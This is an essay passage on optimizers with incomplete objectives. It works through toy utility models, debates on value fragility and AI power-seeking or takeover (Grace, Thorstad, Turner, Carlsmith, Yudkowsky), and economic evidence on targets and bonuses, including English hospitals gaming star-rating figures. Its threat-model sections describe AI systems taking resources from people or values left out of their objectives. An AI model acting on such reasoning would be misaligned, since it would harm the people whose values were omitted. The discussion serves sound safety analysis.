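While there is idle capacity, optimizing the incomplete objective raises true utility close to its best possible value, 4.47, which needs 5 units each of x and y. Once that capacity is used up, every gain in x comes from y. Taking the first two units from y lowers true utility by 0.38, and taking the last one lowers it by 0.84. People are worse off than at the start only when y has fallen to about 0.1, so a comparison with the starting state shows no loss until almost all of y is gone.

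A trade-off can raise true utility. If the world had started with 1 unit of x and 6 of y, the program would have used the idle capacity to raise x to 4. Moving one unit from y to x would then have raised true utility slightly, from 4.45 to 4.47, but further transfers would have lowered it.

New capacity can postpone the trade-off. If an invention raised capacity from 10 to 14 just as the idle capacity ran out, x could reach 11 without any loss of y, and true utility would rise to about 5.05. Some improvements also benefit several attributes at once. A new way of loading parcels might save time and reduce strain on drivers' backs, and every depot could adopt it without leaving less for the others. But a program that can always use more capacity will still take it from y once these gains run out. An exact maximizer that could rearrange everything at once would immediately set x = 14 and y =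 0.

### When the objective needs what it omits

An omitted attribute can last longer if the objective depends on it. Suppose a factory has 10 units to spend, y on its workers' health and the rest on equipment. Output is y(10 − y), because the factory needs both healthy workers and equipment to produce much. A program that maximizes output spends 5 units on health, for an output of 25. If the factory had been spending only 2, the program would raise health spending even though its objective is only output.

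The conclusion of Theorem 1 doesn't hold here, since health ends well above its floor. When health is below 5, more health allows more output, which violates the theorem's assumption of a strictly increasing constraint. Health and output trade off against each other only above 5.

People may want more health than output requires. If they value a unit of health as much as 6 units of output, the total value is y(10 − y) + 6y. This peaks at 64 when y = 8, compared with 55 when y = 5. If the factory had been spending 8 units on health, the program would cut that to 5, the amount that maximizes output, because it treats health only as an input to production.

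This instrumental protection lasts only while the program has no good substitute for workers. Suppose machines can produce *a* units of output per unit of spending without any workers. At *a* = 2, spending everything on machines gives an output of 20, so the program keeps the workers. At *a* = 3, machines give 30, so the program replaces the workers and spends nothing on their health. Total value falls from 55 to 30. The switch happens at *a* = 2.5, and the workers' health stays at 5 until then.

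Kate Vredenburgh, a critic of Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's work on how people might survive AI, suggests that competition with AI systems for resources might leave humanity alive but permanently badly off. In their reply, the three ask why competition that pushed people down to subsistence wouldn't push them below it. As in the factory example, competition might stop at subsistence if the systems still needed human labor. Without that need, or some other protection, it isn't a natural stopping point.

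### Sceptics about resource acquisition

Grace accepts that control over the universe would help with almost any goal, including finding romance, but points out that getting it would be extremely hard and take enormous resources. For nearly all human goals, trying to get it would be a laughable plan. Whether it would be a good plan for an AI system depends on whether the benefits would justify the effort and resources required, and the usefulness of resources doesn't settle that. Grace imagines AI systems that maximize Amazon's market share within broadly legal limits. In this scenario, people buy huge amounts from Amazon and wonder if it's too much, but killing everyone never becomes the best strategy.

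This is a good objection to the assumption that lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources. If taking a unit of land from its residents uses more resources than the land is worth to the optimizer, the optimizer can't gain from the swap in the proof of Theorem 1. But Grace's example still contains a trade-off. The money and time that people spend on unwanted purchases could have gone to other things, and legal limits help prevent anything worse.

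Grace also argues that the case for AI catastrophe proves too much, because a similar argument would apply to corporations. Corporations pursue goals that differ from everyone else's, and they seek power, but people mostly keep the resulting problems under control. But corporations do give up values they aren't paid to protect, as when they pollute, so the comparison is better evidence against unlimited losses than against trade-offs.

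In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) say that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than the rest of humanity because they are made of a limited number of people who coordinate imperfectly, whereas developers can keep making AI systems more capable. They expect people to give these systems harder and harder objectives. Winning an election, for example, becomes harder when the other side also has a powerful AI system. A system that can do what all of humanity can't must find new methods, and they expect most of those to include steps such as acquiring resources. They acknowledge that this rests more on intuition than on quantitative argument. Their argument is a plausible answer to the claim that AI systems will stay too weak to take much, but it doesn't show at what point a system would gain more by taking than by trading.

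Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that resources are useful from the claim that agents will pursue them regardless of the consequences. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no chance of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. The example shows that an agent with several values may leave a useful resource alone. It is less reassuring about omitted attributes, because the bank's customers are protected by Thorstad's concern for them.

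Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up research. It refused and gave moral reasons. The instruction left out people's health, which the model's training had evidently included. An instruction can therefore be much less complete than the objective a system follows.

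Thorstad's main target is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. The theorem concerns an agent that can either enter a room with many reachable states or shut down permanently. For any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favor the room as favor shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents who care enough about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment".

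Thorstad replies that keeping options open is different from taking resources. Removing people could close off options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem favors entering it over entering the room. One could object that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are all much the same, but then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do, which weakens the original argument too. Thorstad's criticism seems right when applied to the conjecture.

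Most of this dispute is about whether AI systems would seize resources from humanity as a whole. A delivery program can use up its drivers' rest without seizing anything, because the company has already given it control of the schedule. Doubts about AI takeover therefore have little bearing on trade-offs among things a system already controls.

### Scale and speed

An optimizer's scale affects how much capacity it uses to take a resource. In the example with a capacity of 10, suppose the people who depend on y resist, and the program uses 1.2 units of capacity for each unit it takes from them. The program then stops at x = 7 and y = 3, and true utility stays at 4.38. If a larger program can overcome the resistance with only half a unit of capacity per unit taken, it takes everything and ends with x = 8.5 and y = 0. True utility is then about 2.92, which is lower than if nobody had resisted,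 because overcoming the resistance used up capacity.

Scale matters for similar reasons in Tarsney's analysis. Most agents that maximize expected utility would be tempted by nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, unless they could already expect very good results or gaining it meant giving up a great deal. In a world with many competing powers, seeking power is risky and closes off other options, so instrumental convergence predicts relatively little. Tarsney also notes that one agent's power doesn't always reduce another's. If friends ordering pizza would each defer to anyone who suggested a topping, each has complete power over the order. Power becomes at least partly competitive when they want different toppings and won't defer.

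Nation-states often have conflicting goals without destroying each other, but Cappelen and colleagues point out that deterrence works only between roughly comparable powers. They also give a simple model of a world with many superintelligent systems. If these systems bargain, those aligned with people get a share of resources roughly equal to their share of all the systems, so people keep something even if most of the systems are misaligned. This result weakens if the systems fight or if the aligned ones are less capable. An omitted value may therefore be safer when several powerful optimizers limit each other, but only if one of them protects it.

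Speed determines how long the good stage lasts. Suppose the program in the first example meets no resistance and adds one unit of x a month. It uses up the idle capacity in four months, and y is gone three months later. A yearly review would miss both the improvement and the decline. A program ten times as fast would finish in about three weeks. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, too, people are guaranteed to be able to keep improving things by changing the objective only if the system doesn't alter the world too much between their interventions.

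### Measuring how close a system is

The score alone doesn't show when trade-offs begin. In the first example, x can rise just as fast after the idle capacity runs out as before. Operators of a deployed system therefore need to track the idle capacity in the resources that named and omitted attributes share. For the delivery fleet, this would include hours spent in queues, empty space in vans and unused time in drivers' shifts. If this idle capacity is shrinking quickly, trade-offs are probably near.

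The company could get more direct evidence from an experiment. It could choose some depots at random, guarantee their drivers another fifteen minutes of rest, and let the program plan around it. If deliveries slow down compared with the other depots, there is already a trade-off between rest and speed, and the size of the slowdown shows how much the extra rest reduces speed. If deliveries speed up, the drivers' tiredness was hurting even the program's own objective.

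If a small change in rest doesn't affect speed, the result is harder to interpret. There might still be idle time, or the program might already have chosen the amount of rest that is best for speed, where small changes make almost no difference. Larger changes in rest can distinguish these cases. If there is idle time, more rest doesn't reduce speed until the idle time runs out. In the factory example, by contrast, raising health from 5 to 6 lowers output by 1 unit, from 5 to 7 by 4 units, and from 5 to 8 by 9 units. Raising it from 5 to 5.5 lowers output by only 1% but increases total value from 55 to 57.75.

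To tell whether a trade-off is harmful, people also need to estimate each attribute's sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of resource. In the first example, the sensitivity is about 0.19 for x and 0.29 for y when the idle capacity runs out, so moving resources from y to x does harm from then on. For the fleet, surveys of drivers and residents could give rough estimates, which only need to be accurate enough to show which attribute currently has the higher sensitivity.

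For an attribute that the objective depends on, the company should also track the price and performance of substitutes. Workers' health in the factory stays at 5 until machines reach a = 2.5, so monitoring health alone would give no warning. Each test must give results early enough for people to act on them. If drivers' exhaustion takes six months to show up in accident records and the program can change every schedule overnight, the company needs an earlier measure, such as hours slept.

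## How much is lost if one value is missing?

Once an optimizer has used up the idle capacity and is taking all it can from an omitted attribute, the harm depends on whether more of something else can make up for the loss. If a town loses one of its two bus routes, it can run more buses on the other, but extra buses can't make up for losing its water supply.

### Substitutes and complements

Two things are *substitutes* to the extent that more of one makes up for less of the other, like butter and margarine. They are *complements* to the extent that each is worth having only with the other, like left and right shoes. Nutrients are often complements, since no amount of bread prevents scurvy in someone who gets no vitamin C.

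Economists often describe the range between these extremes with the constant-elasticity function, U = (½x^ρ + ½y^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ is at most 1. At ρ = 1, utility is the average of x and y, so a unit of one fully replaces a unit of the other. As ρ approaches 0, the function becomes √(xy), which is zero if either value is zero. As ρ falls without limit, utility approaches the smaller of x and y, as with shoes. The *elasticity of substitution*, 1/(1 − ρ), is the percentage by which people change the ratio of x to y when the relative price of the two changes by 1%.

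Suppose the objective includes attribute x but omits attribute y, and x + y = 10. The balanced state, with 5 of each, is worth 5 for every ρ, and no other state is worth more. An optimizer that maximizes x reduces y to its floor. The table shows how much value remains if the floor, or some rule, stops y at different levels.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | U at y = 4 | U at y = 1 | U at y = 0.1 | U at y = 0 |
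| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Infinite | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.95 | 4 | about 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 4.90 | 3 | about 1.0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 4.80 | 1.8 | about 0.2 | 0 |

With the same objective and the same final state, people can therefore lose nothing, half of what they could have had, or all of it. The early losses are little help in predicting which. When the first unit is taken from y, people lose between 0 and 0.2, a difference they could easily miss.

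An outcome that falls short of the best possible can still be better than the starting point. A world that starts with 1 unit each of x and y, and the rest of its capacity idle, has a utility of 1 for every ρ. If the optimizer ends with 10 of x and none of y, utility rises to 2.5 at ρ = 0.5 but falls to zero at ρ = −1. Utility can't fall below zero in this example, so the loss is limited even when all the utility is lost.

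### What a guaranteed minimum buys

Laws often protect a value by guaranteeing a minimum amount of it. Guaranteeing 0.1 units of y would lower the optimizer's score by only 1%. If ρ is close to 0, this guarantee preserves a fifth of the best possible utility, and a guarantee of 1 unit preserves three fifths.

A token minimum helps much less when the complements are stronger. At ρ = −1, utility is roughly 2y when y is small, so the minimum almost completely determines how well off people are. Guaranteeing 0.1 units gives a utility of only 0.2, and even 2 units give only 3.2. Leaving more than the minimum does nothing for the optimizer's objective, so if lawmakers set the minimum at the level where emergencies begin, they should expect people to live permanently on the edge of an emergency.

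A small weight in the objective can have the same effect as a minimum. If the proxy is x^0.99 · y^0.01, the optimizer leaves y at 0.1, and with exponents of 0.9 and 0.1 it leaves y at 1. This works because the proxy is a product. With a weighted sum that favored x, the optimizer would reduce y to 0. Setting a minimum or a weight also requires someone to have thought of the value.

### The case that value is fragile

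Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that losing any one of several dimensions of human value would make the future worthless. "A single blow and all value shatters," he writes, though he adds that only some blows would do this. He doesn't object to a future full of strange beings with pleasures he couldn't understand, but he doesn't expect one unless something that has inherited human values in detail steers toward it.

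One of Yudkowsky's examples is a mind that makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them. This is the most convincing case of a complement, because joy, love and curiosity all seem to need someone who feels them. He admits he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible.

Another example is a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to keep doing the same thing. It finds one superb experience and replays it until the end of time. If repetition adds nothing, that whole future is worth only one superb experience, a tiny fraction of what was possible but more than zero. If each repetition adds something, the future could be worth a great deal. So this example doesn't clearly show that all value would vanish. A third mind feels as if it has found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but has done neither. Anyone who thinks pleasant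 feelings have some value in themselves will consider this a serious loss but not a total one.

Losing one value eliminates all utility only if that value is a complement to the others and is lost completely. Suppose true utility combines ten equally weighted values, each at a level of 1. If one falls to zero and the others stay the same, utility falls from 1 to 0.9 at ρ = 1 and to 0.81 at ρ = 0.5, but to zero if ρ is 0 or less. If that value falls only to 0.1, utility is still about 0.79 when ρ is close to 0, and about 0.53 at ρ = −1. Yudkowsky's examples remove a value completely, so they are a poor guide to cases where some of it survives.

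His related essay *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the top three qualities whose individual loss would destroy most of the future's expected value. But it also says people might want to befriend an alien species that had evolved only these qualities. That suggests a few values are irreplaceable, while people could do without many others.

An optimizer might still serve a value missing from its objective if doing so is useful, just as the factory in the previous section looked after its workers' health because output depended on it. Yudkowsky argues that this wouldn't restore boredom, because most maximizers would explore only as much as was efficient, then repeat the best option they had found. They would find some novelty useful, but much less than people want for its own sake.

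### What the argument still lacks

Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, defines value fragility more broadly, as the claim that if two agents have slightly different values, a future that one of them optimizes very intensely will be worth little to the other. This definition covers wrong weights and distorted concepts as well as omitted values. It refers to the values each agent would hold after careful reflection, and leaves open whether reflection would bring the two agents' values closer together.

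Carlsmith thinks people believe in value fragility mostly because of examples like Yudkowsky's and abstract arguments such as Russell's sentence about unconstrained variables. He thinks neither is enough to show when value is fragile and when it isn't.

The most formal argument Carlsmith has found is that two similar utility functions may agree over a familiar range of states, but an extreme optimizer searches a far larger range, where they no longer agree. A state that scores highest on one function might then be no better on the other than a random state. Carlsmith points out that this is bad only for people who would be unhappy with a random state. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering might be fairly content with a universe of rocks or paperclips.

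When values compete for resources, maximizing one can leave less of the other than a random division would. If x + y = 10, a random division leaves 5 units of y on average, but maximizing x leaves none. Competition for resources is thus a stronger reason to expect a low y than a breakdown in agreement alone. How much people lose when y is low still depends on ρ.

### Values that overlap or are easily satisfied

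Agents with different values often choose the same actions, at least under moderate optimization. Utilitarians who maximize total well-being and those who maximize average well-being would both cure a painful disease, but they disagree about whether to fill a galaxy with people whose lives are barely worth living. Carlsmith suspects that value seems more fragile than it is when people imagine AI systems that maximize paperclips, since paperclips have so little to do with anything people care about. A system with a slightly odd concept of helpfulness or honesty might behave well until it optimized much harder.

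The argument for fragility also seems to imply that a future optimized for one person's considered values would be nearly worthless to a neighbor with slightly different ones. Carlsmith wouldn't be surprised if many such futures were pretty great. This is a reason to doubt the general claim, but it is less reassuring about AI systems, which may differ from people far more than people differ from each other.

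Some values are also easy to satisfy. An agent that wants at least one paperclip would be satisfied in a world run by an agent that wants as many as possible, though the reverse isn't true. An agent that gets 99% of its possible value from a small amount of resources, and needs whole galaxies only for the last 1%, gives up little by sharing. If it cares even slightly about others, and their needs are modest, it can meet those needs with few resources. But Carlsmith notes that this concern has to be strong enough to change what the agent does, since a person can wish every ant well without ever helping one.

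Having several powerful agents wouldn't necessarily help. Carlsmith imagines them dividing up the universe and filling their shares with paperclips, staples and thumbtacks, which is no better for people than paperclips alone. In a reply to the essay, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests that agents who have to coexist face pressure to cooperate, and that a variety of viewpoints makes it less likely that everyone overlooks the same value. If so, complete omissions would be rarer, but an omitted value would still be just as hard to replace.

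Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), accepts that extreme optimization of slightly wrong long-term goals leads to a nearly worthless world, unless those goals give real weight to something exactly right. But Carlsmith doubts that an AI system needs such precise values to follow instructions safely. Recognizing a cat in an unfamiliar photograph takes a less accurate concept of a cat than creating the most catlike image possible. Similarly, a system that uses honesty as a filter, rejecting dishonest options and choosing among the rest on other grounds, can work with a less accurate concept of honesty than one that searches for the most honest possible action.

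Yudkowsky now relies less on the case of a single missing value. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, doesn't rely heavily on the old thesis because current technology is too poor for "that kind of close miss". He worries more that a system will learn some values roughly right in training, but that what maximizes them outside training will be far from what anyone hoped. The economist Robin Hanson's critical review of the book, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), also presents its argument as one about prediction. Someone who knew how natural selection shaped humans couldn't have predicted that they would like ice cream or sex with contraception. If that is the main danger, it would be only somewhat reassuring to find that most values are good substitutes for each other, because a system might get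 many of them wrong at once.

### A precedent in environmental economics

Environmental economists have long disagreed about the same question. Supporters of *weak sustainability* hold that a society can use up natural resources as long as it builds enough machines, knowledge and other capital to make up for them. Supporters of *strong sustainability* hold that some parts of nature have no adequate replacement, so a society has to preserve them separately, however rich it becomes.

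In the constant-elasticity function, the loss depends on ρ, which measures how easily one good can replace the other. Let x be manufactured goods and y be ecosystem services, the benefits people get from nature, such as clean water and pollination. Suppose both start at 10, and over a century x rises to 100 while y falls to 1. At ρ = 0.5, utility triples from 10 to about 30. People could even lose every ecosystem service and still be as well off as at the start with 40 units of manufactured goods. When ρ is close to 0, utility ends near 10, where it started. At ρ = −1, it falls to about 2, and no further growth in manufactured goods could raise it above 2.

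Strong sustainability therefore requires minimum levels, and the case for it is strongest where ρ is negative. But one value of ρ is unlikely to fit all of nature. A treatment plant can clean water in place of a wetland, but it can't replace the birds that nest there. New technology can also make something easier to replace, so today's ρ may be wrong for a decision whose effects last a century.

Economists can estimate substitutability from what people are willing to pay. In the constant-elasticity function, people would give up x for a little more y at a rate of (x/y)^(1 − ρ) units of x per unit of y. If x rises by 1% and y stays the same, this willingness to pay rises by about (1 − ρ)%, so 1 − ρ is the *income elasticity of willingness to pay*. If people's consumption doubles while the supply of an ecosystem service stays the same, their willingness to pay for the service rises by a factor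 of about 1.4 at ρ = 0.5, 2 at ρ = 0 and 4 at ρ = −1.

*Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay* (2023) uses this relationship in a meta-analysis of contingent valuation studies, which survey people on what they would pay for a described benefit, such as protecting a forest. It combines the elasticity with growth rates for different goods to calculate how fast the value of ecosystem services rises relative to market goods. For example, suppose consumption grows by 2% a year and ecosystem services shrink by 0.5% a year. After 50 years, the relative value of a unit of ecosystem services is about 1.9 times as high if ρ = 0.5, 3.5 times if ρ = 0, and 12 times if ρ = −1. In all three cases, a cost-benefit analysis that kept today's relative values would favor using up nature too quickly.

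### What people's choices can reveal

Surveys like these are useful evidence about human preferences, but they mostly compare richer and poorer people's answers about limited changes, and an optimizer that ignores a value may remove nearly all of it. Comparing people who have very different amounts of the thing being valued would give better evidence. If the constant-elasticity function is right, halving y should also raise willingness to pay by a factor of 1.4, 2 or 4 for the same three values of ρ. A much steeper rise at low levels of y would mean something people seem happy to trade away becomes irreplaceable when scarce.

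Some people refuse to name a price for a forest or a species. They may regard it as irreplaceable, or they may object to pricing it. Economists can try to tell these two reasons apart by offering compensation in kind, such as a larger forest elsewhere. The choices people make under real deprivation are stronger evidence, though hardship also changes what they are able to care about.

Data from ordinary life can fit two very different utility functions equally well. Suppose the first is the constant-elasticity function with ρ = 0.5, and the second is the same when y is at least 1 but is multiplied by y when y is below 1. A person who has always had at least 1 unit of y could not tell from their choices within that range which function describes them. With 10 units of x and none of y, the first function gives a utility of 2.5 and the second gives zero.

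## What does economics already know about unpriced and unmeasured goods?

A firm that maximizes profit has an incomplete objective, because profit leaves out anything nobody pays or charges the firm for. The same is true of an employee on a bonus and a supplier whose contract covers only part of what the buyer wants. Economists have studied such cases for about a century and have tested some of their conclusions on real workers and hospitals.

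### Harms without a price

An *externality* is an effect of a transaction on people who aren't party to it. Suppose the parcel company can send up to five vans down a street each night. The first run earns $500 and each further run earns $100 less than the one before, so the fifth earns $100. Each run costs the residents $250 in lost sleep. The company doesn't count that loss, so it makes all five runs. It earns $1,500 and the residents lose $1,250, for a net gain of $250. Three runs would have earned $1,200 and done $750 of harm, for a net gain of $450.

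The English economist Arthur Pigou argued in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) for taxing such activities so that private costs match social costs. With a tax of $250 a run, the company would lose $50 on the fourth run, so it would stop after three. In effect, the tax adds quiet to the company's objective with a weight that the government chooses.

The government has to be able to count the runs and estimate the harm. A tax of $50 wouldn't stop any of the runs. A tax of $450 would leave only the first, and the net gain would be $250, the same as with no tax. The tax also applies only to the number of runs, so if the company switched to louder vans, the residents would sleep worse but the tax bill would stay the same.

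Ronald Coase pointed out in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the two sides might reach the same result by bargaining. If the residents have a legal right to quiet, the company can afford to buy their permission for three runs but not for a fourth. If the company has a right to drive, the residents can pay it to cancel the last two runs, which are worth less to the company than the quiet is to the residents. The street gets three runs in both cases, but the side without the legal right pays.

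This requires clear rights, and bargaining has to cost less than the deal is worth. Suppose organizing the street costs the equivalent of $300 a night. If the company has the right to drive, canceling two runs would gain only $200, so nobody organizes and all five runs go ahead. If the residents have the right to quiet, a deal to allow three runs gains $450, so it is still worth making. Coase knew that bargaining is often too expensive, and that the initial legal rights then matter a great deal. Each household may also hope that its neighbors will pay, and people who aren't born yet can't bargain.

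These are special cases of the first welfare theorem, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe as a kind of alignment. If people can trade everything they care about, including effects on third parties, and markets are perfectly competitive, then trade leads to a state where nobody can gain without someone else losing. Profit is then a harmless objective because prices carry all the information it leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that people can't fully trade some of the things they value, such as fair treatment or caring for their own children.

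### Why strong pay can backfire

Governments can tax only what they can measure, and much of the value of people's work is hard to measure. In *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), the management scholar Steven Kerr collected examples of organizations that reward the wrong thing. Universities hope for good teaching but reward professors mainly for research. Orphanages hope to place children in good homes, but if their budgets depend on how many children they house, their directors have a reason to make adoption difficult. Kerr blamed such mistakes partly on a fascination with simple, quantifiable measures.

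*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a model for calculating how strong a reward should be, which Kerr's paper doesn't do. In one example, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, t₁, and higher-order thinking, t₂. Test scores measure the first with some random error, and nothing measures the second. The school pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α per unit of measured performance.

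The teacher's effort on test preparation, t₁, and other work, t₂, has a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so the teacher puts some effort into both tasks even without a bonus. With a bonus, the teacher does more test preparation, until the personal cost of another unit equals the bonus α for it. If the two tasks compete for the teacher's energy, the extra preparation makes other work more tiring. The teacher then cuts t₂ by C₁₂/C₂₂ for each extra unit of t₁, where the subscripts stand for second derivatives of C.

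If B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of another unit of each kind of teaching, the best bonus is

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

The numerator is the value of extra test preparation minus the value of the teaching it displaces. In the denominator, r is the teacher's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the error in the scores. Noisy scores make pay unpredictable, and the school has to compensate the teacher for that risk, so more noise means a smaller bonus.

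Suppose B₁ is 1 and each unit of test preparation displaces half a unit of teaching children to think. If B₂ is also 1, the numerator is 0.5 and some bonus is worthwhile. If B₂ is 2, the numerator is zero, and the school should pay a flat salary even if the test measures basic skills perfectly. If B₂ is 3, the school would ideally pay less for higher scores. If the two kinds of teaching make each other easier, C₁₂ is negative, which raises the best bonus.

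The case for flat pay is strongest when an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on another. Suppose a builder will happily work ten hours for a fixed price, and the job's value is the hours spent on careful work multiplied by the hours spent on finishing on time. With a fixed price, the builder has no preference about how to divide the time, so he spends five hours on each, as the customer wishes, and the value is 25. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads him to spend all ten hours on punctuality, a corner solution like the van crew's, and the value falls to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this argument to explain why home remodeling contracts seldom reward timely completion, although delays are common and disruptive.

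Besides weakening the bonus, employers can give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another, restrict the activities that compete with a neglected task, or make the worker an owner. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit performance pay. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant loses some of its long-term value, whereas a manager on a sales bonus might neglect it to raise this year's sales.

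### Secret inspections in Chinese factories

The theory is hard to test because researchers usually can't observe the neglected quality either. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, solved this by secretly hiring inspectors. The researchers studied 126 workers at five factories in Fujian, China, who did simple jobs such as packaging clocks and alarm devices. The factories recorded how much each worker produced but inspected at most 5% of the goods and didn't trace defects to individuals. After a baseline period, each worker spent roughly a day with a bonus for output above an hourly target and another day with only an encouraging letter. Half the workers got the bonus first.

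The bonus raised output by 16.2% compared with the letter alone, but quality fell. Workers made 0.9% of all possible mistakes in the baseline period, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. In a regression that allows for differences between workers, the increase in the mistake rate from the letter to the bonus is much larger, at 72.4%. The regression uses logarithms, which are undefined at zero, and about a quarter of the hours had no defects, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The factories still got more defect-free goods per hour with the bonus than without it, so the bonus could have been worth paying if defects weren't too costly.

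The results depended on how the factory normally paid its workers. For hourly workers, the bonus raised output by 29.0% and the defect rate by 97.0%. For workers already on piece rates, output rose by only 3.7% and defects didn't rise significantly. In the version they later published, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) also found a significant loss of quality only among hourly workers. This is probably because piece-rate workers were already working close to their limits.

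The letter alone raised hourly workers' output by about a fifth, so they evidently had some idle capacity. The regression for all workers showed no increase in defects from the letter. These results roughly fit the idea that mild pressure uses up idle capacity and stronger pressure starts to reduce whatever the objective omits.

Most earlier studies found little or no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is often because someone was monitoring quality. Windshield installers on piece rates had to replace faulty work at their own expense. An earlier experiment in one of the Fujian factories found no trade-off on a task whose quality managers could observe. When an economics journal paid referees to meet a deadline, they reported faster and their recommendations to the editor were no worse, though their anonymous comments to authors got slightly shorter. Performance pay for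 teachers in Kenya and India improved the results it rewarded without harming the other results that researchers measured. So an attribute left out of a pay formula can still be fairly safe if people can see when it gets worse.

### Targets in English hospitals

In the early 2000s, the English health service gave each of its organizations a yearly star rating based on about 50 kinds of targets. Poor ratings exposed managers to public shaming and a greater risk of dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes dramatic improvements in the official figures. The share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. By March 2003, hardly any patients on England's waiting lists for planned hospital admission had waited over a year, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern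 Ireland, none of which used star ratings.

Some of this reported improvement was not real. In 2004/05, official figures showed 96% of emergency patients leaving within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had. Investigators found signs that a third of ambulance services had altered their recorded response times to under eight minutes. Some hospitals exploited a loophole by leaving patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entering.

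In a case closer to pure omission, a hospital met its target for new patients at an eye clinic by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. New patients got appointments on time, but at least 25 follow-up patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the overall improvement was genuine, because nobody had systematically audited the data.

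Later studies were more favorable to the targets. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) used Scotland as a comparison and estimated that the targets cut the average wait for planned treatment by 13 days. They found no apparent reduction in emergency care and no decline in the quality measures they examined. Some hospitals had manipulated their waiting lists by suspending or removing patients, but apparently without harming anyone's health. These national averages are good evidence against widespread neglect, though they could easily miss harm on the scale of that at the eye clinic.

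The four-hour target may even have saved lives. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) find that it shortened affected patients' time in the emergency department by 21 minutes and reduced their mortality by 14%, although mortality wasn't part of the target. It also distorted medical decisions, because doctors ordered more tests and admitted more patients to meet it. In an earlier version (2019), Gruber and colleagues report that many of the extra admissions seemed to be placeholders.

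The four-hour target applied in every region, so researchers couldn't compare hospitals with and without it. Instead, they looked at the spike in patient departures just before four hours and estimated what the pattern would have been without the target. This method assumes that the patients staff hurried through weren't healthier to begin with, and the patients' recorded characteristics support that assumption.

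The 14% figure is for deaths within 30 days, and the proportional effect shrinks over time. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, in *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, estimates that one-year mortality fell by 0.3 percentage points, from 9% to 8.7%, which implies about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. Most of the benefit went to patients with conditions that respond to quick treatment. The target left out survival but improved it, because faster treatment helped patients survive. At the eye clinic, by contrast, new appointments and follow-ups competed for the same doctors' time.

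### How people fill the gaps in contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe strategic gaps in contracts as well as unavoidable ones. A party who knows about a likely problem may keep quiet because raising it would reveal information that weakens their position. The parties may also leave a question open because a judge will know more about the circumstances later.

People still sign such contracts because they don't have to rely on the text alone. Courts read implied terms into an agreement, such as the hurricane exception missing from the contract for peas. The parties can renegotiate when they learn something new, starting from the old contract. Ownership settles much of the rest, because the owner of an asset decides how to use it in any situation the contract doesn't cover. According to economic theory, ownership should therefore go to the side whose decisions in those situations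 matter more.

Social norms fill many smaller gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the robot that knocks over a vase while moving boxes with a person whose contract also pays per box and doesn't mention vases. The person walks around the vase, because breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or getting a bad reputation, and would probably make the person feel ashamed. But if the boxes held medical equipment for injured people, nobody would care about the vase, unless the patients considered it sacred and thought breaking it would anger the gods.

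By default, a robot rewarded for moving boxes has no reputation to lose and no sense of shame, and a court can't usefully fine it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think programming in a community's norms is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They propose building machines that can predict what a community would judge wrong in a particular situation and that treat that judgment as a penalty.

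Since the proposal was written in 2018, language models have made its first half much more realistic, but the second half is still harder.

They also apply the multitask model to machines. Designers can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but they can't easily reward it for making room for other drivers, so they may have to reward speed less than they could. This works only if the reward for speed competes with something else. A smaller bonus changes how a teacher works because the bonus competes with the teacher's own willingness to do the rest of the job. If a machine's objective is speed alone, halving the reward for speed changes nothing, because the same plan still scores highest. Flat pay doesn't work for such a machine either. A teacher on a salary still teaches, but a pure reward maximizer with a constant reward has no reason to prefer one action over another.

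### Are AI systems enough like firms?

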